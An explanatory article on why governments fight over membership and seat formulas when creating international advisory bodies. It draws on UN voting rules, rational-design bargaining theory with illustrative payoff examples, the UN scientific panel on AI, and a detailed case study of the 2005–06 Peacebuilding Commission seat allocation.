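# Membership and composition disputes in setting up international advisory bodies on AI

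## What an advisory body is and how one gets started

An international advisory body is a group that governments set up to assess a subject, report on it or make recommendations, without the power to bind them. The UN's Economic and Social Council alone oversees seventeen such commissions and expert committees, according to its *Subsidiary Bodies of the Economic and Social Council* (2024). Their subjects include statistics, tax and the transport of dangerous goods. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a newer advisory body, a scientific panel of 40 experts on artificial intelligence.

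Governments often agree that an advisory body should exist well before they agree on who belongs to it. They have to settle its membership (which states or people hold the seats) and its composition (the rules for how many seats there are and how they are divided among regions, categories or kinds of expertise). This can take months or years, even though the body's advice will not be binding.

### Who holds the seats

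In some advisory bodies the members are states, and each government chooses its own representative. ECOSOC's eight functional commissions, including the Statistical Commission and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, work this way. So does the UN Peacebuilding Commission, which advises on countries coming out of war.

In other bodies, the members are experts who serve in their personal capacity and represent neither a government nor an employer. ECOSOC's Committee for Development Policy and the AI panel are examples. States keep much of their influence, because they usually nominate the candidates and a body made up of states usually appoints them, but disputes over seats concern people and disciplines as well as countries. ECOSOC also lists bodies of "governmental experts", such as its committee on dangerous goods. Their members are specialists but come from governments, so for seat disputes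 these bodies belong with the bodies of states.

A two-tier body has one organ for governments and another for experts. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where scientists write the assessments and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls that approval the climate panel's sharpest independence problem. Approval also lets every government influence the summary, even if none of its scientists helped write the assessment.

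Advice normally goes to a parent organ, which can reopen it. ECOSOC often endorses what its commissions have negotiated, but it may review their recommendations and renegotiate their draft resolutions. A state that fails to get a seat on an advisory body may therefore still have a say later if it sits on the parent organ.

### Consensus and voting

Whether one government can block a new body depends on how the meeting considering it makes decisions. In UN practice, consensus means that a meeting adopts a text without a vote because nobody formally objects, even if some delegations disagree with it. The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), collected the UN lawyers' opinions on this in a note on its own procedure. A delegation can put a reservation on the record without breaking the consensus, and a delegation that announces it is not taking part counts as absent. Only a formal objection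 or a request for a vote breaks the consensus.

In the General Assembly, breaking the consensus leads to a vote. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the General Assembly* (2025), most questions need a simple majority of members present and voting, while "important questions", which include the budget and elections to ECOSOC, need two thirds. Abstentions do not count either way. Because the UN Charter gives each state the right to vote, the chair cannot refuse a request for one, even if every other member would rather avoid it. A lone objector can therefore prevent consensus but cannot block the decision. The *General Assembly Simulation Handbook* (2026), a training text from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA), reports that the Assembly adopted 72% of resolutions without a vote in its most recent session, so more than a quarter went to a vote.

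Treaty meetings, where the parties to a convention gather to run it, rely more on consensus. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer usually asks after discussion whether there is consensus and, if no party formally objects, declares the matter decided. Much therefore depends on the presiding officer's judgment. An objection leads to a vote if the rules provide for one as a fallback. If they allow only consensus, the proposal fails, so any one participant can "hold the others to ransom", a phrase UNCITRAL repeats. *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts how Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 at a negotiating conference that could act only by consensus, and how the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

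A body can also use either voting or consensus in its own meetings. An organ that the Assembly creates inherits the Assembly's committee rules, including majority voting, unless the Assembly or the organ itself decides otherwise. Many such organs work by consensus anyway. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to seek consensus first and vote only if that failed. By 2007 it had held one formal vote, in 1978, on moving its secretariat to Vienna. When its members could not agree on parts of a draft convention, they put those parts in square brackets and left them to a later conference. The possibility of a vote probably still puts pressure on objectors, who know they could lose if they hold out. Objectors don't face that pressure in a body that can decide only by consensus.

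### The five regional groups

The UN shares out seats through five regional groups of states, which exist to make the geographical distribution of seats equitable, according to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*. The table compares the groups' sizes with two seat formulas. One is for ECOSOC, a principal UN organ with 54 seats, and was set by the General Assembly in 1971. The other is for the Committee on Conferences, a small body with 21 seats, and appears in the United Nations' *Current membership*. The 1945 figures come from UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, and the current ones from a count of the states listed in the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*.

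| Group | States in 1945 | States now | ECOSOC seats | States per ECOSOC seat | Committee on Conferences seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 4 | 54 | 14 | 3.9 | 6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 54 | 11 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Eastern European | 6 | 23 | 6 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 20 | 33 | 10 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Western European and other | 12 | 29 | 13 | 2.2 | 4 |

ECOSOC has one seat for about every two Western states and one for about every five Asia-Pacific states. The Committee on Conferences also favors Western states, but by less, with one seat for roughly every seven Western states and one for every 11 Asia-Pacific states. The UN therefore has no single formula to copy, and a group that wants more seats on a new body can usually find a precedent that supports its case.

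Some countries fit the scheme badly. The United States belongs to no group, but counts as part of the Western one in elections. Türkiye takes part in two groups, but counts only as Western in elections. Israel has also sat with the Western group since 2000, at first temporarily. Not all international bodies use these five groups. *Regional Groups*, a list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), shows that the Conference on Disarmament has its own, with China as a "Group of One". A seat formula based on "regional groups" therefore needs to specify which list applies.

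### From mandate to first output

Setting up an advisory body usually involves nine steps, though in practice some are combined. For example, the first meeting's agenda often includes choosing officers and adopting rules.

1. Political mandate. A summit or a General Assembly resolution records that governments want the body, typically in a sentence or two. At a summit that works by consensus, one objection can keep the sentence out. In the Assembly it can only force a vote.

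2. Terms of reference. Diplomats negotiate the text that fixes the body's task, composition, reporting and duration, and the parent organ adopts it. In the Assembly any member can propose amendments, which members vote on before the text itself, or ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph. The Assembly's budget committee must also have a chance to report on the cost before members vote on anything that spends money. None of this amounts to a veto, but it gives an objector several places to slow things down.

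3. Division of seats. The parent organ decides, in practice after the regional groups have bargained. Bodies of experts may use caps in place of quotas: the Assembly's advisory committee on the budget may not have two members from the same state. A group that thinks its share too small cannot block the formula in the Assembly, though it can withhold consensus from the whole package.

4. Nomination. States put forward themselves or their nationals, often through their group. A group that offers exactly as many candidates as it has seats leaves the electors nothing to choose. The Assembly's rules do not govern how a group picks its candidates, so whether one member can hold up the choice depends on the group's own practice. The alternative is an open call. For the AI panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the Secretary-General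 the job of running one and recommending 40 names.

5. Appointment. The parent organ either elects members one by one or approves a slate, a complete list that it must accept or reject as a whole. Assembly elections use secret ballots. Candidates who reach the required majority take their seats, and the rest go to further ballots with a narrower field. After three inconclusive rounds the field opens again, then narrows again, and so on until every seat has an occupant. The UN General Assembly rules put no limit on the number of rounds. One state cannot stop an election, but where the threshold is two thirds, a minority of just over a third can drag it out. With a slate, a state that dislikes one name has to oppose all of them or swallow it.

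6. Election of officers. The members choose a chair, one or more vice-chairs and usually a rapporteur, who presents the body's report. The Assembly's committee rules call for a secret ballot if there is a contest, and for attention to geography, experience and competence. In a body that can act only by consensus, one objection can leave the chair empty.

7. Rules of procedure. The body settles how it will take decisions and approve its reports. For an organ of the Assembly the inherited committee rules fill the gap while members argue. A body that governments create outside the Assembly has no such cushion unless its founders write one in, and if it must adopt its first rules by consensus, a single member can hold up everything after them. Expert bodies have a further difficulty. The Charter right to demand a vote belongs to states, so an expert in a personal capacity can rely only on whatever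 the panel's rules provide. The AI panel's terms of reference contain no rule for settling disagreements among its members.

8. First meeting. The secretariat convenes it. Under the Assembly's committee rules the chair may open a meeting with a quarter of the members present but needs a majority in the room for any decision. One absentee changes nothing, though a boycott by half the members would.

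9. First output. The members approve a report or recommendation, and in a two-tier body governments may have to approve it as well. If approval takes consensus, one objector can block the text or water it down. There is an old safety valve for this. By UN custom, UNCITRAL notes, a report by an organ of states or a body of governmental experts records any dissent, generally in the dissenter's own words, so the others can publish without pretending to agree.

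### Operational bodies and stalled ones

An advisory body is operational once it has its members, officers and working rules and has begun substantive work. The rules can be provisional if the body is actually making decisions under them. A body stalls when it has not become operational by the date its founders set or could reasonably have expected.

Measuring a stall requires the dates of the decision to create the body, its expected start, and its actual start. The decision date should be that of the political mandate rather than the terms of reference, because much of the fighting happens between the two. The AI panel, for example, first met about 17 months after its mandate of September 2024 but only six months after its terms of reference. The expected start is the least certain of the three dates. Some founding texts name a date, while others only imply one, for instance by naming a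 conference at which the body must present its first report. If the text does neither, the length of the stall is a matter of judgement.

A secretariat can convene an advisory body's first meeting long before the members know how they will work, so the date of that meeting may not mark the body's actual start. *Special Research Report No.3*, by the independent research group Security Council Report, records that the Peacebuilding Commission elected a chair and adopted provisional rules on 23 June 2006, but its members had not settled who would chair its country meetings, what those meetings would produce or how to adopt the results. Twenty years later, the Secretary-General told the AI panel at its first meeting that it still had to establish its working methods, set priorities and form working groups, the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific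 Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports.

Even "first meeting" can be ambiguous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* dates the AI panel's first meeting, which was virtual, to 3 March 2026. In April, the dpa-AFX news story *UN Panel On AI Begins Work On Global Impact Study* described the first in-person meeting as still to come.

The date of the first output, by contrast, is too late, since a body must work for some time before it publishes a report. Where nobody recorded when substantive work began, the two dates at least give a range. For the AI panel, that range is 3 March to 1 July 2026, when the panel released its preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

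## Why governments fight over seats on bodies that cannot bind them

Governments care who writes an advisory body's reports because other organs often turn those reports into rules, budgets and programs. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), a standard text on why such institutions differ so much, argues that states "fight over institutional design because it affects outcomes". It treats membership as one of five features that states bargain over, along with the range of issues, the centralization of tasks, control over decisions and the flexibility of the rules.

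Their framework separates two obstacles to cooperation. An enforcement problem exists when a state can gain by cheating on a deal. A distribution problem exists when several deals would each leave everyone better off, but states disagree about which one to choose. In their example, Canada and the United States know how many salmon the West Coast fleets will catch but argue over each country's quota. Allocating seats on an advisory body is also a distribution problem. The body has almost no enforcement problem, because members promise nothing that they could cheat on, but governments still have to settle who gets the seats.

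### What a seat is worth

A member of an advisory body helps decide what the body studies and which options reach the parent organ, while a government without a seat usually has to react to a finished text. Governments understood this when they set up the Peacebuilding Commission. Security Council Report records that some saw the permanent Security Council members' guaranteed seats as a way to bring in a veto "through the back door". Some developing countries also worried that donors would steer the Commission's work, and wanted its members to negotiate every text formally so that they could control the result.

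The membership of an expert body also affects whether anyone uses its advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argues that efforts to apply science are more effective when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. Salience means relevance to a decision someone has to make, credibility means technical soundness, and legitimacy means that people with different interests and values regard the process as fair. An earlier paper by the same group, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), examines how these qualities can trade off against one another when the same information has to satisfy several audiences. For example, a panel chosen purely on publication records may impress scientists but look unfair to governments whose universities have few people on it.

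Both sides in a seat dispute can draw on this work. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating the AI panel's experts and a loose channel for giving the panel administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries' position appeals to legitimacy and the richer countries' position to credibility, but each also suits the governments that held it.

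The research by Cash and his colleagues supports the claim that perceived fairness affects whether people use advice. In the cases they studied, which included water management in the United States, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries, people were already producing advice for somebody. The research does not settle disputes over how many seats a region should get, such as whether Africa needs six or eight.

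A seat formula can also carry over to later bodies. Koremenos and colleagues note that states imitate features of institutions that have worked in similar settings. They also point out that a membership decision limits who has standing in the next negotiation. Their starkest example is the decision of 1944–45 that left Germany and Japan out of the Security Council, which neither country had reversed by 2001. Changing an advisory committee is much easier than changing the UN Charter, but a regional group that accepts a small share of seats once can expect others to cite it the next time.

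States can have a reason to hold out for seats even on a body that matters little to them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modeled cooperation as two linked phases, in which states first bargain over a deal and then enforce it. Earlier theorists had argued that cooperation is more likely when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats has more to lose. Fearon agreed that long horizons help with enforcement, but found that they can also make states bargain harder and delay agreement, since a better deal will benefit them for longer. An advisory body has little to enforce, so a long horizon helps it little but can still delay agreement just as much. On this reasoning, founders should expect a harder fight over a permanent body than over one with a three-year mandate.

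Tingley finds a related result for bargaining between sides whose relative strength may change. If a side expects to be weaker later, the more it values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful conflict now. The analogy is loose because the conflict Tingley considers is war, but a government that expects a bad precedent to weaken it in every later negotiation has the same kind of reason to refuse to compromise in the first one.

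### Scarce seats and cheap delay

Any government can read an advisory body's published reports, even without a seat, so the benefits of the advice are mostly shared. The benefits of membership are harder to share because a seat for one state or expert means one fewer for the others. Koremenos and colleagues regard distribution problems as most severe when one side's gain is the other's loss, and dividing a fixed number of seats comes close to that.

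Koremenos and colleagues conjecture that states should restrict membership when cheating is a serious danger and widen it when the main difficulty is dividing the gains, because more members means more possible trades. They present these conjectures as plausible generalizations rather than formal results. In an advisory body, cheating is a small danger and dividing the gains is a large difficulty, so its founders should let almost everyone in. In practice, founders often cap the number of seats to keep meetings manageable, which makes seats scarce. Koremenos and colleagues also expect larger numbers to slow negotiations and reduce each member's control, so founders who lift the cap to avoid a fight over seats may get slower meetings.

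A government loses little by delaying an advisory body. It goes without some months of reports, for which it may have substitutes at home, but it loses no legal right or protection, because the body could not have granted any. Other governments also go without those reports, but the delaying government has no reason to consider their losses unless they can penalize it for the delay.

### A worked example

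Suppose, for illustration, that a state loses 1 unit from a six-month delay and gains 3 units from a seat. Blocking is worthwhile if the expected gain, which is 3 times the increase in the state's chance of a seat, exceeds the 1 unit lost. The chance must therefore rise by more than about 33 percentage points. A state with a 20% chance should hold out if it expects this to lift its chance above about 53%.

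More generally, the threshold is the cost of delay divided by the value of the seat. The table varies both numbers.

| Invented case | Cost of six months' delay to the objector | Value of the seat | Blocking pays if it raises the chance of a seat by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Advisory body whose formula will set a precedent | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Binding body with no urgent task | 2 | 12 | 1/6 |
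| Binding body that the objector urgently needs | 8 | 12 | 2/3 |

A seat on a binding body is normally worth more than one on an advisory body, because its holder can shape decisions that others must obey. That makes blocking more attractive. But delay may also hurt the objector more, if it wants the rules that the body would make. Binding bodies may therefore stall more or less often than advisory ones, depending on which effect is stronger. Delay also does less harm when a body only gives advice, so the lower value of its seats is not enough to support the common expectation that governments will settle quickly.

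Decision rules matter just as much. An objection will rarely meet even a low threshold if other governments can outvote it, but it may be enough to win the seat if the meeting requires consensus.

Stalls can also last longer than anyone planned. A state that commits in advance to holding out for a year needs the delay to raise its chance of getting the seat by about 67 percentage points, and the losses from an 18-month delay would equal the value of the seat. But governments usually decide as they go. Once the first six months have passed, they can't recover that loss, so only the loss from the next six months matters. If they expect another six months to raise the chance by another 35 points, holding out is still worthwhile, and the state can drift into a delay that it would have rejected at the start.

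Rivalry makes this worse. Suppose two states want the same seat, which is worth 3 units to either of them, and each loses 1 unit if the body is delayed by six months. If neither blocks, they have even chances, which are worth 1.5 to each. If only one blocks, it gets the seat and ends up with 2, while its rival ends up with −1. If both block for the same six months, their chances are even again and each ends up with 0.5. Whatever the other does, each state does better by blocking, so both block, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If 40 other governments are waiting for the body and each also loses 1 unit, together they lose 40 units because of a dispute over a seat worth 3.

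The example leaves out some risks that discourage real governments from delaying. An objector may lose goodwill it needs elsewhere, or the others may go ahead without it.

### Quarrels from elsewhere and states that stay out

Diplomats at the UN meet the same counterparts in many negotiations at once, and they carry grievances from one to another. According to Security Council Report, divisions among the Peacebuilding Commission's members in 2006 partly reflected disputes over a cap on the UN budget and over management reform. Those disputes were unrelated to the Commission's work with countries coming out of war. UN agencies can also bring in their own disputes. Oweke describes agencies with overlapping mandates on AI competing for shrinking donor funds and lobbying governments to take positions that would protect those mandates.

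Linking issues can help states reach agreement. If one state cares more about seats and another more about the budget, each can give way on the issue it values less. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to link issues for this reason, especially when the gains from a single issue fall mostly to a few. But they also warn that linkage adds bargaining costs and makes it more likely that someone will hold up the agreement to extract more. The diplomats who negotiate an advisory body's seats also often have no authority to concede anything on the budget, so they can't make that trade themselves.

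Some objectors have extra leverage because the body would be worth much less without them, so they can gain more by staying away than a small state can by speaking. Koremenos and colleagues observe that excluded states may evade or undermine an institution's rules, and that on many issues a few states drive the outcome however many take part. The Soviet Union relied on this leverage when it demanded parity (equal seats for the two Cold War blocs) on the UN's outer space committee.

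A government's threat to stay away can be weaker than it looks. Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, find that some withdrawals hasten an organization's death, but that the departure of a dominant regional power can instead prompt reform, bring countries back in or leave the organization more resilient. They studied withdrawals from existing organizations. A new body is probably more fragile because it has no staff or routines to carry it through a boycott. The effect of a boycott also depends on the body's task. A panel that summarizes published AI research can work without a government's cooperation as long as that country's scientists keep publishing, but a body that needs confidential test results from companies probably can't.

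### When seats are a pretext

A very different explanation is that governments use disputes over seats to hide other objections. A government may dislike the subject, distrust the UN as the body's home, or fear that the body's advice will become regulation. Saying so openly can leave it isolated. Complaining about regional balance is safer and attracts allies, since some group always has a reason to feel underrepresented. The government can also keep complaining for as long as it likes, because no formula satisfies everyone.

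The worked example strengthens this explanation. A government that would rather the body did not exist gains from every month of delay, so it has reason to keep blocking indefinitely, even with no prospect of a seat. Long stalls over small bodies are therefore easier to explain by opposition to the body than by a wish to join it. If seats were the only issue, one would expect governments to settle the dispute by adding a few more.

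Security Council Report's account of the Peacebuilding Commission partly supports this view. It attributes the procedural controversies before the inauguration largely to the lack of a shared view of what the Commission would do and how. An argument about procedure can therefore stand in for one about purpose, even if it is not a pretext. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a brief for the United Nations University, Gray (2026) distinguishes bodies that lack administrative capacity from bodies whose member states are unwilling or unable to authorize meaningful action. She warns that redesigning an institution cannot make up for missing political authorization. Changing the seat formula will therefore not resolve a dispute in which governments' real objection is to the body itself.

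But the same case also counts against the pretext theory. The Commission was one of the few UN reforms on which governments broadly agreed in 2005, and the Latin American states that complained most about their share wanted to join it. They took the General Assembly seats that made up part of their shortfall, and El Salvador became a vice-chair. Governments that only wanted to stop the Commission would have had little reason to take the seats or the post.

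Negotiators can test whether a state's demand for seats is a pretext by meeting it and seeing whether the state joins. For the result to be informative, the state has to specify its demand before they make an offer, preferably in writing and as a number. They then need to meet the demand in full, because a state that sincerely wants the seats might also reject a partial offer. If the state takes its seats and lets the work begin, the dispute was probably about seats. If it raises a new objection of similar weight, the case for a pretext becomes much stronger.

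The test can mislead in both directions. A state may refuse because its government has changed or because it had a second, genuine grievance all along. It may also join in order to obstruct from inside. Koremenos and colleagues argue that membership reveals a state's intentions only when joining demands a lot, as when NATO requires candidates to reform their armed forces. Joining an advisory body demands very little, so a state's behavior over the first few meetings is better evidence than its acceptance of the seat.

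The test is also risky, because the other states have to give up the seats before they learn whether the objecting state is sincere. That state's earlier positions can help them decide whether to take the risk. A state that supported the mandate and later objected to the seat formula is more likely to be sincere than one that opposed the body from the first draft. Sometimes the test is unnecessary. The United States openly objected to the UN's AI panel itself, so extra seats were unlikely to win its support.

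A government's motives are often mixed. Its foreign ministry may want a seat on the body while another ministry opposes creating it, and the delegation's position may change as one or the other gains influence.

### What the design theory leaves out

The rational-design account assumes that states know what they want and build institutions to get it. Wendt (2001), in *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, objected that this account ignores both rival explanations and deeper ones that would explain why states have those preferences. In a seat dispute, for instance, a government may insist on regional balance because it thinks balance is right, or want a seat because its neighbor has one. Neither motive requires any view about what the body's advice will do. Wendt also argued that explaining past institutions takes a different kind of knowledge from designing new ones, which is a reason for caution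 in using the theory as a guide to design.

Duffield, in *The Limits of ‘Rational Design’*, accepted the aims of the Rational Design project but found limits in its scope, analytical framework and empirical tests. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, studied informal bodies, which have become more prominent in recent decades. He called the explanation that states choose such bodies because they suit the problem at hand "weak and incomplete", and looked instead to states' preferences and power. An advisory body's weak mandate may therefore be the outcome of a power struggle, and the governments that lost the argument for a binding body may carry on the fight over seats.

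Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge the gap that is most serious for seat disputes. They call institutional design "usually contentious" but study the institutions that result rather than the bargaining. Their conjectures can help explain why a body ends up with wide or narrow membership, but do little to predict whether its founders will need six weeks or three years to agree. Fearon's model deals with delay more directly. It gives a reason to expect hard bargaining over durable arrangements, but doesn't estimate how long a particular stall will last.

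### How often bodies stall or lapse

The best counts of failure among international organizations cover only established organizations, but seat disputes do their harm earlier, while a body is being set up. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 intergovernmental organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, including 47 (about 8% of all 561) that ended within ten years of their founding. To enter the dataset, an organization needed at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets, so a body that never agreed on its members would not appear in it.

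Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured activity as well as survival. She classed about 52% of international economic organizations since 1950 as alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress toward their goals. About 38% were "zombies", which kept operating but achieved little, and about 10% were effectively dead. Her sample covers only organizations that had a secretariat at some point.

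Gray's 2026 brief says that international organizations "very rarely die outright", which seems to conflict with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's death rate of 39%. Much of the difference comes from definitions. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organization as dead if another one replaced or absorbed it, which accounts for 101 of her 218 deaths. Without them, the rate falls to about a fifth. Only 48 organizations died through inactivity, the outcome closest to a body that stalls for good. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data also include the two world wars, when many organizations collapsed, while Gray's begin in 1950.

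Neither set of figures applies easily to advisory bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni excludes organizations created by other organizations, and many advisory bodies, including those under the General Assembly and ECOSOC, were created that way. She cites earlier research which found that such offshoots died at a significantly higher rate between 1981 and 1992. But she also finds that technical and scientific organizations are less likely to die than others, and that those with global membership tend to survive longer. A scientific advisory body created by the UN therefore has some traits linked to shorter survival and others linked to longer survival.

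Organizations also fail for many reasons besides composition, so a lapse alone is not evidence of a fight over seats. Gray attributes an organization's vitality largely to whether its secretariat can attract good staff and whether governments let the secretariat make policy. Politics among the members can also stop an organization. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic body founded in the late 1980s, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

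Well-documented cases can show how a dispute developed and what ended it, but not what share of advisory bodies stall, or what share of stalls come from disputes over seats. The Peacebuilding Commission and the outer space committee attract attention because governments argued over them in public. Committees that filled their seats quickly leave historians little to write about, and proposals that collapsed before any resolution may leave no record.

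To answer those questions, a researcher would need a list of every advisory body that the General Assembly and ECOSOC agreed to create over a fixed period, with the three dates needed to measure each stall. The researcher would also have to record the reason for each delay, since late funding and slow recruitment can hold up a body just as a seat dispute can. The list would still leave out proposals that were never adopted.

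## Dividing seats among states: the UN Peacebuilding Commission

The Peacebuilding Commission first met almost six months after the start date world leaders had set. Governments spent most of the delay dividing its 31 seats among the five regional groups. Official records cover nearly every step, so it is possible to count the seats each group held before and after the bargain.

### From the summit to the founding resolutions

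A panel advising Secretary-General Kofi Annan proposed the Commission in 2004. World leaders adopted the idea at a summit in September 2005, and the *2005 World Summit Outcome* said the Commission should begin its work "no later than 31 December 2005". The leaders also agreed on four kinds of member: states from the Security Council, states from ECOSOC, leading financial contributors, and leading providers of troops and police.

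Member states disagreed about which UN organ should create the Commission. According to Security Council Report, the Council's five permanent members wanted it under the Council, while many other delegations wanted the General Assembly to create it and hold it to account. Jan Eliasson, the Swedish diplomat who presided over the Assembly that year, later recalled that some states thought the Commission lacked legitimacy because many governments had no prospect of a seat under the four categories (*Statement by the President of the United Nations General Assembly*, 2006).

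Negotiators dealt with the first dispute by having the Assembly and the Council adopt identical texts. For the second, they reopened the wording agreed at the summit, which Eliasson called a very difficult decision, and added seven seats for the Assembly to fill. These seats were meant to compensate regions underrepresented in the other categories.

Eliasson noted in his statement of 20 December 2005 that delegations had first seen the draft on 14 December. Both organs adopted it the day he spoke, eleven days before the deadline, and nobody had yet chosen any members. The Commission would almost certainly have started late even if governments had agreed on the seats at once.

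The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1645* (2005) and its twin, Assembly resolution 60/180, put a standing Organizational Committee in charge of the Commission's agenda and rules. Its 31 members come from five categories:

- seven members of the Security Council, "including permanent members"
- seven members of ECOSOC, elected from the regional groups
- five of the ten largest financial contributors to the UN, chosen by those ten
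- five of the ten largest providers of military personnel and civilian police, chosen in the same way
- seven states elected by the General Assembly, with regard to the regional balance of the whole Committee and to countries that have recovered from conflict

A state can hold a seat in only one category at a time. The United States, for example, sits as a Council member and so does not take a contributor's seat. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission decides everything by consensus.

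### The permanent members' seats

The words "including permanent members" did not make clear whether all five permanent members would sit or only some. The Security Council settled this in a ten-minute meeting. The record of the UN Security Council's *5335th meeting* (2005) shows that it adopted resolution 1645 by 15 votes to none and went straight on to a second text, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1646* (2005). The second resolution gave seats to all five permanent members and two seats, filled every year, to the Council's ten elected members. Thirteen states voted for it, while Brazil and Argentina abstained.

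Brazil argued that the second resolution departed from what the Assembly and the Council had just agreed. It wanted the Council's seats to rotate, with no permanent membership. Argentina objected that states are legally equal and should have no privileges. Algeria voted in favor, but only "after much hesitation", because it thought the second text hardly matched the first.

The permanent members had a good legal defense of their fixed seats, because Resolution 1645 let the Council select its seven members under its own rules, and the Assembly had accepted the same wording by consensus that day. The vague wording had allowed both organs to adopt the founding text before the end of the year, but it left many Assembly delegations resentful. Security Council Report still found anger about the fixed seats when the Commission opened in June.

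Some of the alarm about a hidden veto was misplaced, because the Commission works by consensus and Fiji had the same power inside it as the United States. The permanent members' advantage was that they would always be there to object, while other states could object only during their terms. They may also have gained some control over later changes. The founding resolutions called for a review after five years and required the Assembly and the Council to approve any resulting changes by the same joint procedure. Security Council Report noted that people were already asking whether the permanent members could veto such changes.

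Fixed seats for five members also left only two for the rest of the Council. Denmark and Tanzania took these in January 2006, and Argentina and Peru, the Latin American members of the Council that year, raised concerns about their region's future chances. The region did get one of the two seats in at least some later years. According to United Nations notices, the Council chose one African and one Latin American state for 2009 (Burkina Faso and Mexico), 2012 (Morocco and Colombia) and 2015 (Chad and Chile).

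### How Latin America and the Caribbean ended up with one seat

The table sorts the founding members by category and regional group, using the list in the record of the UN General Assembly's *82nd plenary meeting* (2006). The last row shows how many of the 31 seats each group would hold if seats were divided in proportion to UN membership. It uses today's group sizes, which have barely changed since 2006.

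| Category | African | Asian | Eastern European | Latin American and Caribbean | Western European and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| ECOSOC | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Financial contributors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Troop and police contributors | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total before the Assembly's seats | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 24 |
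| General Assembly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Final total | 7 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Proportional share of 31 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 | |

Latin America and the Caribbean could be largely excluded without anyone intending it. The region has no permanent member of the Security Council, and it won neither of the two Commission seats for elected Council members. The financial contributors chose Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, while the troop contributors chose Bangladesh, Ghana, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Only ECOSOC, which elects by region, chose a member from the group, Brazil.

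ECOSOC then made the imbalance worse. It had seven seats to fill, enough for one per regional group with two left over. In resolution 2006/3, ECOSOC (2006) gave one extra seat to Africa and one to Asia. The resolution mentions the need for recovery from conflict "particularly in Africa", which is a reason for the extra African seat. It gives no comparable reason for the extra Asian seat, and Asia already had six seats without it, compared with one for Latin America and the Caribbean.

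The order in which ECOSOC and the Assembly acted mattered because the Latin American states had to accept a visible loss in ECOSOC and trust the Assembly to make up for it. The final totals could have been the same if ECOSOC had given both spare seats to the Latin American group and the Assembly had then given more to Africa and Asia.

### Settling four categories on one timetable

The Assembly could not share out its compensating seats until it knew how many each group already had, and groups bargaining in ECOSOC had little reason to concede anything before they knew what the Assembly would give them. The two negotiations ran in parallel for months. A list of ECOSOC (2006) drafts includes one of 29 March, a revision two days later and a second revision on 12 April. The text that ECOSOC adopted in May was also numbered as a second revision, so the wording may have been ready almost four weeks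 before its adoption.

Eliasson broke the deadlock by setting a date. In a letter of 3 May, issued by the United Nations (2006), he told all delegations that on the afternoon of 8 May he would present a draft on the Assembly's seven seats. He had consulted the president of ECOSOC and the diplomats coordinating the two groups of contributors, and expected their decisions before the Assembly met. He noted that this schedule would let the Assembly decide before it elected the new Human Rights Council on 9 May.

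The troop contributors sent their names on 5 May and the financial contributors on 8 May. ECOSOC approved the regional split of its seats on the afternoon of 8 May, and the Assembly took up its own draft at 4:35 p.m. that day. ECOSOC would not elect its seven members until 12 May, but the Assembly needed only the number from each region, which ECOSOC had just fixed.

Both decisions passed without a vote, although the Latin American states were dissatisfied. According to the UN General Assembly record of 8 May, Colombia, speaking for the group, regretted that the draft did not reflect its key proposal. It said that the Commission ignored equitable regional representation and would consist mainly of donors and troop contributors. The second claim was slightly overstated. Ten of the 31 seats are reserved for contributors, and adding the five Western states that joined through the Security Council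 and ECOSOC brings the total to 15, just under half.

The group probably could not have stopped the decision, since it had 33 votes in an Assembly where 190 states cast ballots the following week. A vote was conceivable, because earlier that afternoon the Assembly had voted on a resolution about UN management after almost two decades of settling such matters by consensus. By stating its objections and letting the text pass, the group put its complaint on the record and kept the three seats on offer.

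### What the bargain contained

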